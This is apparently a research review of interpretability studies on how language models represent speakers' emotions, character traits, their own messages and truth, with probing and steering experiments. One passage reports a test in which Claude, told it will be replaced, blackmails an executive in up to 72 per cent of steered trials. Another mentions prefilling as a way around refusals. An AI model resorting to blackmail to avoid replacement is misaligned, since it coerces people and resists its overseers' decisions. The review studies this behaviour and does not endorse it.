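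The same preference for the stronger feature causes errors when a probe's labels are in the wrong frame. If m is stronger than the product and all the data come from one role, the probe learns m and gives inverted answers in the other role. With data from both roles, m alone can't predict the label, so the probe has to rely on the weaker product. Its success then depends on how strong the product is relative to the noise. Researchers can't assume the product is there, since Othello-GPT apparently had none strong enough for a linear colour probe to use.

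## Emotions and traits of the speakers in a conversation

Emotions in a conversation can be labelled as the user's or the Assistant's, or as the present speaker's or the other speaker's. The first scheme is like labelling Othello discs black or white, and the second is like labelling them "mine" or "yours". Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two schemes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model's emotion directions distinguish the present speaker from the other speaker, rather than the user from the Assistant. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a related pattern for character traits in the open model Qwen3-32B and tested which parts of it the model uses. The studies are not fully independent, because Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is an author of both.

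### Whose emotion do the directions follow?

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their 171 emotion directions from the model's activations on stories. The prompt required each story to convey an emotion through behaviour, speech and circumstances, without using the emotion's name or synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also found the patterns that explained half of the variation in activations on neutral dialogues, and removed those patterns from the emotion directions. Most of their readings come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

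They then wrote eight messages that should produce a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They read the emotion directions at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", right before the reply. The two readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). Readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the first 20 tokens of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message (0.87 against 0.59). So the same direction can reflect the user's emotion at one token and the Assistant's a few tokens later.

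An emotion direction does not always reflect a speaker's emotion. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to 8,000, a dangerous overdose. With the larger dose, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message. This activity matches the alarm that a sensible reply would express, rather than the user's mood or the tone of the message.

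The researchers therefore say the directions track the "operative" emotion, the one that matters for understanding the current text and predicting what comes next. In most dialogue this is the present speaker's emotion, because that speaker usually produces the next words, which reflect their mood. "Present speaker" is a convenient name for these directions, but "relevant to the next words" may be more accurate.

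### The two-by-two grid

To separate the speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with an emotion chosen at random for each. An excited person might talk to a melancholy AI, for example. Each dialogue had six to ten exchanges, and both emotions had to be evident without being named. The researchers relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and computed four directions for each emotion:

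| | Read on the Human's turns | Read on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| **The Human's emotion** | present speaker | other speaker |
| **The Assistant's emotion** | other speaker | present speaker |

The emotion directions matched by whether the emotion belonged to the present speaker or the other speaker, rather than by character. The direction for the Human's anger on the Human's turns was very similar to the one for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turns. The two other-speaker directions, for the Human's anger on the Assistant's turns and the Assistant's anger on the Human's turns, were also very similar to each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly at right angles. The directions from the stories were closer to the present-speaker ones.

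Because the two groups are nearly at right angles, one activation can represent both speakers' emotions with little interference. A researcher can track the Assistant's anger through a whole conversation by using the present-speaker direction on the Assistant's turns and the other-speaker direction on the Human's. A single linear probe for "the Assistant is angry" would tend to fail to distinguish the two speakers.

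The same pattern appeared when generic characters replaced "Human" and "Assistant", both in plain transcripts and in transcripts framed as a story that the Assistant tells at a user's request. In the story version, the Assistant produces every word of the dialogue, yet the directions still tracked whichever character was talking. The "present speaker" can therefore be a character inside a story rather than the Assistant who narrates it.

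This supports the argument that a model will reuse one code for everyone the same rules apply to. If the argument is right, chat training should also add something specific to the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing significant of this kind, though they do not rule it out. "Very similar" directions could still differ by speaker. Two directions with a cosine of 0.9, for example, are 26 degrees apart, so the part that depends on the speaker would be 23 per cent as strong as the part they share. Comparing emotion directions is also a poor way to find a general marker of the Assistant's turns, such as the self-index discussed in the next section, because subtracting the average over emotions removes any marker that is the same for every emotion.

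Two findings suggest that the emotion directions come from the first stage of training, before the model learns to play the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues applied their directions to the version of Claude from before chat training, and the readings correlated with those from the finished model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used 205,200 new stories to compute directions in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training. The main axis again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But none of Hollowell's five research questions concerned the split between speakers, so the replication does not show whether Gemma has the same grid.

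A representation of the present speaker can also look like a sense of self. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports directions for pain in 25 models. These directions respond to both first-person and third-person sentences, but more strongly to the speaker's own pain. A model that represents the present speaker more strongly than other people would show this difference whoever the speaker was. The study calls the result consistent with the model representing pain as its own, but not sufficient to establish that it does.

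### Tracking the other speaker, or reacting to them?

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with both kinds of direction as it answered the message "Hi, Claude." Adding the present-speaker direction for "afraid" produced a plea for help. Adding the other-speaker direction for "afraid" produced reassurance ("You're safe"), and the one for "angry" produced an apology. But the steered replies were often garbled, and the other-speaker direction for "surprised" produced a welcome from a luxury car dealership.

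These replies suggest that an other-speaker direction includes the present speaker's reaction. The researchers checked which present-speaker directions each one most resembled:

| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar present-speaker emotions (cosine) |
|---|---|
| angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |
| afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
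| proud | amazed (0.29), surprised (0.29), thankful (0.27) |

The present speaker's emotions also tended to be less intense when the other speaker's were more intense (a correlation of −0.47), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was nearly uncorrelated (0.07).

This makes the other-speaker directions harder to interpret. A reply to an angry person is likely to contain an apology, so a researcher who averages activations over such replies will pick up "sorry" even if the model does not separately represent the other person's anger. The cosine of 0.36 between "sorry" and the direction for an angry partner suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It means that "sorry" accounts for about 13 per cent of that direction's squared length, although several reactions together could account for more. The dialogues may also be biased. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that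 the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions more faithfully when the two emotions made a natural pair. That model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, so the results may partly reflect what it had learned about how people respond to one another.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion directions follow the text too closely to represent a lasting mood, such as the sadness a person still feels while discussing the weather after terrible news. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for such moods. They used dialogues with an introduction that states how one speaker feels, and varied how that feeling relates to what the speaker says next. The probe chooses among 15 emotions, so chance accuracy is about 7 per cent.

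| What the speaker does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| expresses the emotion | 71% |
| hides it behind another emotion | 76% |
| talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| writes a story with a different emotion | 76% |
| discusses somebody else's emotion | 83% |

The probe was more accurate in three of the other four conditions than when the speaker expressed the emotion, which should be the easiest case. Traces of how the model wrote each kind of dialogue may have helped. The neutral-topic condition is the strictest test because the researchers only added an introduction to existing unemotional dialogues, so the speaker's words give no clue to the emotion. The probe's accuracy of 39 per cent there suggests that some information from the introduction reaches later tokens. That information could be a lasting mood or just a trace of an emotion word that the model recently read.

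The probe failed to pick out emotional passages in ordinary documents, and its readings there were also very low. This failure is informative because other emotion directions can pass the test. Hollowell ran a similar check on the story-based directions in Gemma and found that the top passages did fit the emotions. Each direction's readings were higher on these passages than on ordinary text, by up to 3.9 standard deviations for "playful" but by less than 1.2 for vague distress such as "upset". Even these directions were imprecise about individual tokens. At least 52 per cent of them peaked on tokens whose own meaning could not explain the reading.

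Sofroniew and colleagues give two reasons they could have missed a lasting state. The model may represent it non-linearly, so that no weighted sum can read it. Or the state may stay in the *keys* and *values* of earlier tokens, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. An attention head at a later token compares that token's query, another such list, with the earlier keys and copies information from the values whose keys match. A probe that reads the tokens in between would then miss the information. The researchers' finding that a person's emotion direction becomes active again at a later "her" fits this second explanation. The model may also keep no such state at all.

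They also looked for hidden emotions. For each of 210 pairs of emotions, they generated 100 dialogues in which a speaker feels one and shows the other, and computed directions from the felt emotion. These directions responded to *deflection*, in which the situation implies an emotion but the speaker does not show it. The anger direction was active when people denied being angry. Steering with the sadness direction made the model write a grieving man's answer as saying that he was fine and just needed to be alone.

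Behaviour in a blackmail test supports the interpretation that the deflection directions labelled "feels angry" captured not showing anger. In one scenario, the Assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials without steering and in 72 per cent with the ordinary "desperate" direction added. Steering with the deflection directions had little or no effect. It would probably have had a larger effect if they represented anger or desperation that the Assistant was concealing.

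### Slots for the current and the previous character

Bogdan and Lindsey asked how much information a model's activation at any one token contains about all the characters mentioned so far. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story, in four sentences each. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient". The researchers recorded Qwen3-32B's activation at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the trait of every character introduced by that point.

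An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights for "brave". If the model encodes "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" along different directions, these weights cannot suit both. The *multi-slot probe* has several sets, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much to rely on each slot at a given token:

score for a trait = α₁ × (score from slot 1) + … + α_K × (score from slot K)

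The shares α₁ to α_K add up to 1 and depend on the activation. The researchers trained the slots and routers together, without deciding in advance what each slot should represent, and then looked at when the probe used each slot.

| Number of slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
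| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

For each prompt, a probe has to identify a character's trait from a token 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 times. In 32 of these cases, the character is the one being described at that token, and in another 28 it is the one described just before. A probe that got the first 32 right and guessed the rest, with a 1 in 15 chance each time, would score 27 per cent. One that got all 60 right and guessed the rest would score 46 per cent. These figures are close to what the probes achieved with one and two slots, which helps to explain the first two rows.

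In the four-slot probe for Qwen3-32B, one slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read nearly unrelated directions. Accuracy was almost perfect for the current character, high for the previous one and lower for earlier ones, except that the first character in the list remained readable until late in the prompt.

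The two slots also arrange the traits differently. If "brave" and "ambitious" are close together in one slot, they need not be close in the other, and the overall match between the two arrangements was weak (0.34). The representations of the previous character's traits are therefore not simply a rotated copy of those for the current character. In Claude, by contrast, the present-speaker and other-speaker directions arranged the emotions in much the same way.

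These slots depend on the order of the descriptions, not on who is speaking. To bring in the speaker, Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the Assistant take turns describing characters, and used five slots. The current-character and previous-character slots appeared again. Another slot represented characters that the current speaker had described earlier, so it held the Assistant's characters on the Assistant's turns and the user's on the user's turns. The researchers found no fixed "user slot" that held the user's characters on everybody's turns. The one asymmetry was that characters the user had described remained readable for somewhat longer.

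In a variant, the user and the Assistant each described themselves in one turn, using the same kinds of description in the first person. The probe treated these like descriptions of anyone else, and further tests on Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Qwen model also found no special treatment. This is weaker evidence about the self than it may seem, because the Assistant's self-description was invented. In one example, the Assistant said it woke at dawn without an alarm, so the model had little reason to treat the description as information about itself.

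The current and previous slots appeared in all three models, but the additional ones were less dependable. Qwen3-0.6B had only those two, and the Qwen and Llama models organised the slots for conversations differently. Bogdan and Lindsey also report that the clean pattern broke down when one turn described several characters, which is common in real conversations.

### What the model does with the previous character

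Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the information about the previous character mainly by *patching*, which copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, a list might give one trait each for Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol and David, in that order (Alice is "tall", Bob is "cool"). The character after Alice is Bob, but if Alice and Carol swap places, it is David. The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the swapped version into the original. Although those sentences are identical in both versions and only the text before them differs, the copying pushed the model's answer away from Bob and towards David. The model therefore uses the record of the previous character to work out the order.

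The model also uses this record to compare adjacent characters. The researchers asked it whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, then steered at the word "cool" in Bob's sentence to indicate that the previous character was uncool. This made the model more likely to report opposite traits.

The same information had almost no effect on simpler questions. When the researchers changed Alice from "funny" to "tall" and copied only the activations on Alice's sentence, the model became more likely to answer that the list contained somebody tall. Copying the activations on Bob's sentence, from which a probe can also read that Alice is tall, had almost no effect. The results were the same when they asked for the name of the tall character. For both questions, the model uses the information on the tokens where the text describes Alice and makes almost no use of the copy on Bob's sentence.

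A probe for "the previous character is tall" would therefore give a correct reading, but it would mislead a researcher who assumed that the model relies on what the probe reads whenever it answers a question about Alice. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes using only eight emotion directions distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. Removing those directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than a removal of random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount.

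Some sentences seem to require the model to store facts about two people at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", followed by a question about who does what. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each object and guessed the other would score 75 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the chance level of 50 per cent, and several much larger open models made frequent errors. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

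Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both frontier models at the time of the study, mostly answered correctly. They may store both facts at the same token, or they may avoid the problem by storing one at the word "food" and the other at the full stop after it. The researchers could not look inside these models, so the limits they found in Qwen3-32B may not apply to more capable ones.

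## What counts as the self in a language model

If Claude's emotion directions follow whoever is talking, a researcher studying the model's own anger has to decide what "own" refers to. It could be the present speaker, who changes with every turn; the Assistant, a character with a name and a fairly stable personality; or the source of the model's earlier messages, as opposed to text from the user or a document. In an ordinary chat, all three are the same whenever the Assistant is replying, so people rarely need to separate them.

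### The shopper and the two gods

Philosophers have studied what is missing when someone knows all the facts about a person but doesn't realise that he is that person. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but now he had a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess".

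"I" is an *indexical*, a word like "now" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess, and stopped when he realised that he was that shopper. He argues that no name or description can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. The same applies to "now". A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon and get up only when he realises that it starts now.

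Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes this to an extreme. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each would learn something by finding out which god he is. Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Somebody who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. A god who believes "I live on the tallest mountain" ascribes to himself a property that only one of the two gods has. Philosophers call beliefs of the second kind *self-locating*.

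The gods have a complete absolute record but lack the one fact that would convert it into a relative one. This kind of fact affects how people act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks John while he is hiking with David. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. A language model that represents "the user is angry and the Assistant is calm" similarly needs information about which of them it is writing for before it can choose the next word.

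Philosophers disagree about whether these beliefs form a special category. Cappelen and Dever (2013), quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, call the entire topic "an illusion", while Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still defends it. Researchers can experiment on language models without settling this, because they can change which messages the model receives as its own, keep the rest of the text the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

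### Two copies, a pirate and a forced word

In three situations, the meanings of "self" refer to different things. In the first, two copies of one model talk to each other. Each copy receives its own messages as Assistant messages and the other's as User messages, so the two copies read the same words with opposite labels. In the second, a user asks the Assistant for a story in which a pirate narrates, "I was furious." In the third, someone other than the model writes the start of the Assistant's reply and lets the model continue. Developers call this *prefilling*, and people also use it to get around a model's refusals.

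| Situation | Present speaker | The Assistant | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy reads the other's message | the other copy | a character that both copies play | the user by label, but a model with the same weights wrote it |
| A pirate narrates a story | the pirate | the storyteller | the model |
| Somebody prefills a word | the Assistant | the Assistant | the Assistant by label, but somebody else wrote it |

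The last column shows that even "source" is ambiguous. It can mean the label the conversation assigns to a message or the message's actual origin, which the model can only infer from the content, the style or traces of its own earlier processing. Experiments on self-recognition have tested both, with different results.

### A mark on the model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained Othello-GPT, made the most thorough study of the label in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They count a model as having a functional self if it can distinguish what belongs to its own role in the conversation from everything else it reads, and they leave aside whether it has experiences. They expect this self to have two levels, by analogy with animals. Nearly all animals process their own signals differently from outside ones (a singing cricket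 suppresses its response to its own chirps), but few species have passed the mirror test. In a model, the lower level is the *self-index*, a difference in activations that marks a message as the model's own, and the higher level is the ability to say which messages are its own.

A chat model reads a conversation through a template that puts a header in front of every message. The header gives the role: Assistant, User, or System, which usually carries the developer's instructions. Li and colleagues took 150 short neutral descriptions that contain no "I" or "you" and placed each one in an Assistant, a User and a System message. The description was identical in all three versions, so any difference in how the model represented it came from the header and other formatting that the template adds. They describe the activation at a given layer and token as

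activation ≈ content + offset (only in an Assistant message) + everything else

where the offset is the self-index. If it accounts for most of the effect of the role, the User and System versions should lie close together and the Assistant version should stand apart. To test this they computed

R = distance between User and System versions ÷ average distance from the Assistant version to those two

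and the equivalent ratios for the other two roles. If the User and System versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from each, R is 0.25 for the Assistant and 1.6 for the other roles. A layer carries a self-index if the Assistant's ratio is the smallest in at least 80 per cent of 75 texts that the researchers had set aside for testing. A model has one if this is true of some layer beyond the first third, either on the message itself or at the point where the reply begins.

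Thirteen of 25 open-weight models, from 14 developers, met this criterion. The count alone is not very informative, since one of the three roles usually has the smallest ratio, and in some models that role would be the Assistant even if the differences between roles were arbitrary. The index's relationship to behaviour is more informative. Li and colleagues asked each model whether "you", "the user" or "the system" wrote the message, and counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for messages from either other role.

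| | Recognises its own messages | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a self-index** | 7 | 6 |
| **Has none** | 0 | 12 |

If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of all seven falling among the thirteen would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, although two of the seven belong to the Qwen3.8 family and two to gpt-oss. The word "recognises" also covers a wide range of results. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for others, but in the editing experiments EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for only 24 per cent of Assistant messages and 5 per cent of User messages. The pattern also held when the message answered a request instead of opening the conversation.

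The index also affects the model when nobody asks about authorship. Li and colleagues measured how much the predicted next words differed between the Assistant version of a message and the other versions, then divided this by the difference between the User and System versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models with no index, 1.3 in those with only an index, and 5.1 in those that recognised their messages. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the Assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the User and System versions halved. A mark that lasts like this would be available at every token where a researcher might want to read an emotion.

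The result for Qwen3.8-27B depends heavily on formatting. Its template adds an empty reasoning block to Assistant messages. Without that block, and with the model answering directly, only 9 of 64 layers carried the index, all in the first fifth, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. This result would no longer count as a self-index under the study's definition. When the model reasoned before answering, 51 layers kept the index and it still identified 63 per cent of the messages as its own. In gpt-oss, the index and the recognition weakened somewhat under a similar control but survived. The index may therefore be largely a response to extra tokens in some models, though it is not just that in every model.

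### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues then edited the index in six models, one of which they tested both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which Assistant and User versions of a text differed most. In the *removal* edit, they replaced an Assistant message's values along these directions with those from the User version. The *installation* edit did the reverse to a User message.

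Removal brought the rate of "you" down to 7 per cent or less in every case. This is partly expected, since removal makes an Assistant message resemble a User message where the two differ most, but it shows that the answer depends on a handful of directions among thousands. Installation gives stronger evidence, because the edited message has none of an Assistant message's formatting. It raised the rate of "you" every time, closing 60 per cent of the gap between User and Assistant messages in gpt-oss-20b but only 9 per cent in GLM-5.3-Flash. Eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The models still answered at least 93 per cent of unrelated questions correctly, such as what the last number in the message was.

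A direction that changes the answer to "who wrote this?" might serve that question only. The researchers therefore designed a game in which authorship matters but nobody asks about it. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter, and the model then has to move. If the announcement is in an Assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in a User message, the model should guess a number. Two of the six models could not tell the cases apart even without edits. The others chose the right role in all the trial games, and the edits then changed how often they acted as the setter, here in percentage points under one of two wordings of the instructions:

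| Model | Assistant's announcement, index removed | User's announcement, index installed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | +66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering directly | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | −4 | 0 |

Every change was in the predicted direction, and random directions had almost no effect. But some edits did nothing, and the results vary with the wording (under the other instructions, removal lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 41 points when it reasoned first). A model that still plays the setter after removal must be using another source to determine its role. Li and colleagues conclude that recognising one's own messages is "a readout of the self-index". The edits support that well for the direct question, but for the game it is safer to conclude that the index is one of several sources the models can use.

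Researchers do not know why some models develop an index. Qwen3.8-27B has one, but its predecessors Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B do not, even though all three share the same architecture. Scores on a science benchmark also don't predict which models have one. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is training in which a model acts as an agent and has to keep its own records separate from web pages and tool results.

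### Recognising text without a label

None of the models had written the 150 descriptions, so Li and colleagues' experiment concerns the label alone. Other experiments show that chat models also respond to the actual origin of a text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token while it reads, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by all five. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed this even when its answers appeared in a User message, although the effect was largest in the Assistant's turn. The version of Llama from before chat training showed no such preference.

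A model's response to its own text seems to become less dependent on the Assistant label during training. G. and Lindsey tracked OLMo-3 32B through its training stages. After the model had learned to imitate example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text only in Assistant messages. After it was then trained on preferences between replies, its entropy was lower on its own text in User messages as well. In a conversation between two copies of a model, a signal that appears under both labels would respond to both copies' messages, so each copy would need the label to tell its own messages from its partner's.

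When part of a model's answer is prefilled, the role label is misleading because it marks text the model did not choose as the model's own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". Asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added a direction for the forced word to the activations on the original sentence, before the answer. Claude accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding a different word's direction, or adding the right one after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it said with earlier activations that represent what it was about to say. Lindsey stresses that such abilities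 are unreliable.

G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, prefilled "Haggis is", and had it report whether somebody had started its answer. It usually reported that somebody had. When they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from "Describe haggis", it stopped reporting this. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must make the comparison when it reports, not as it reads. The comparison did not use the directions that track entropy and surprise, so at least in this model, being more certain about its own text is separate from being able to identify that text as its own.

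### The Assistant's special place

These results leave open what part the Assistant plays as a character. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, again in each role or as the ordinary Assistant, and answered whether "me" or "someone else" had written them. The summaries appeared inside a User message, so the label did not reveal who had written them.

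The model mostly used "me" to mean the role it was playing. On average, it claimed summaries from its current role as its own with a probability of 0.78. As the Assistant, it claimed 89 per cent of the librarian's summaries and 5 per cent of the pirate's. Similarity between two roles cannot fully explain these judgements, because they were not symmetrical. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

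G. looked for a quantity that would predict these answers. For roles far from the Assistant, such as the pirate and the dragon, the best one was

advantage = entropy when reading as the Assistant − entropy when reading in the current role

The model tended to claim it had written a text when it could predict the text better in its current role than as the Assistant. How well the text's real writer would have predicted it mattered less. G. also tried each of the other 22 roles in place of the Assistant in this comparison. The Assistant ranked among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive roles, but it was a poor reference for roles that resemble it. So although "me" is relative to the current role, the model may judge it against a fixed reference, the Assistant. G. suggests that the model weighs "I wrote this" against "the Assistant wrote this", but calls that speculative.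 The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

Activations provide a second line of evidence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations over the replies. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. On a scale of 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end. On the other main directions it was nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the end. The *Assistant Axis* is the closely related direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

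Steering along the axis changes who the model presents itself as. When Qwen3-32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, but when steered away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful character. The models also drifted along the axis without steering, particularly in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature.

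The axis measures how much a reply resembles the Assistant's usual manner, not whether the message is the model's own. A reply in a pirate's voice still appears in an Assistant message, so Li and colleagues' index should mark it, but it lies far from the Assistant on the axis. The importance of the axis may also partly reflect the choice of roles, since a list with fewer characters like ghosts and bards might produce a different main direction.

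The Assistant can have a special place among a model's characters and still be the same kind of thing as the others. When Lu and colleagues steered models that had no chat training along the axis, the text shifted towards helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This fits *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training a model only on third-person stories about human characters also changed the Assistant's traits, as though it were "just another character". Bogdan and Lindsey found no special coding for the Assistant's self-descriptions, which is consistent with this view.

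### From the present speaker's anger to the Assistant's

A model can separately encode how the present speaker feels and whether that speaker is the model (the self-index). Together, these codes could identify the Assistant's anger, with the self-index as the role variable. How hard it is to do this with a linear probe depends on which anger the researcher wants to read.

Suppose the present speaker's anger and the self-index are each 1 or 0. Their sum is 2 for an angry Assistant, 1 for an angry user or a calm Assistant, and 0 for a calm user. A linear probe with a threshold of 1.5 can therefore detect when the Assistant is voicing anger. Tracking the Assistant's anger through the user's turns as well would require an interaction term, because the probe would have to switch to the other-speaker direction on those turns.

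Even the simpler probe fails on the pirate's story. The model writes every word of it, so the index is present throughout, and the present speaker is furious. The sum is therefore 2, even though the anger belongs to the pirate. The probe would also need to detect whether the Assistant is speaking for itself or for a character. Position on the Assistant Axis might help distinguish the two, but Lu and colleagues measured it over whole replies in a role, not on single lines of dialogue.

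No one has tested whether any model combines these codes. The evidence for speaker-relative emotions comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the 25 models that Li and colleagues examined. Twelve of those models had no self-index, so we cannot assume that Claude has one. Researchers could test the question directly in an open model such as gpt-oss-20b. They would first check that its emotion directions follow the present speaker, then install the self-index on a user's angry message without changing the emotion. If the model uses the index to attribute the anger, it should apologise as if the outburst were its own, instead of soothing the user.

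## Truth and deception: from whose point of view

Whoever makes a claim in a conversation may or may not believe it. When a chatbot playing a flat-earther writes "the Earth is flat", the sentence is false, but the character believes it. Researchers usually train a truth probe on short statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and label them by the facts. The facts are the same whoever is talking, but the activations may depend on the speaker. If they do, the choice between frames still matters, because the probe can learn something other than the facts.

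### Four things a truth probe might read

Suppose a probe reads a model's activations on the statement "The Sun goes round the Earth". Its score could reflect whether the statement is true, whether the current speaker believes it, whether someone else in the text believes it, or whether it is the answer one would expect from the preceding text.

| Setting | Is it so? | Does the speaker accept it? | Does somebody else believe it? | Is it the expected answer? |
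|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant answers an ordinary question | no | no | no | no |
| The user has mentioned an uncle who is sure of it | no | no | yes | no |
| The Assistant plays an ancient astronomer | no | yes | no | yes |
| The Assistant plays a game of giving wrong answers | no | no | no | yes |

In ordinary chats, the true answer is also the one the Assistant accepts and the one that is expected. A probe trained on such data could get a perfect score by detecting whether an answer is true, accepted by the Assistant, or expected. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) makes the general point that a probe's success in predicting a label does not show which variable it relies on. Whether a statement is true also depends on which world it describes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has a separate category for fictional truths, such as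 "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers".

Models can represent a character's belief separately from the facts. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang gave two small models stories in which a character holds a false belief. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and an all-knowing reader's, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they answered questions about beliefs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as a distinction between self and other. But an all-knowing reader's beliefs match the story's facts, so the probes may only distinguish the character's belief from those facts.

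### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The third-person sentence "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe it" describes an ordinary mistake. If Robin says "It is raining, but I don't believe it", she sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation of Moore's paradox is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so Robin denies in her second clause the belief she implied in her first.

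Researchers therefore can't easily use a probe on sincere speech to separate what a text presents as fact from what its speaker accepts as true. They need speakers who are mistaken, lying, reading aloud or playing a part.

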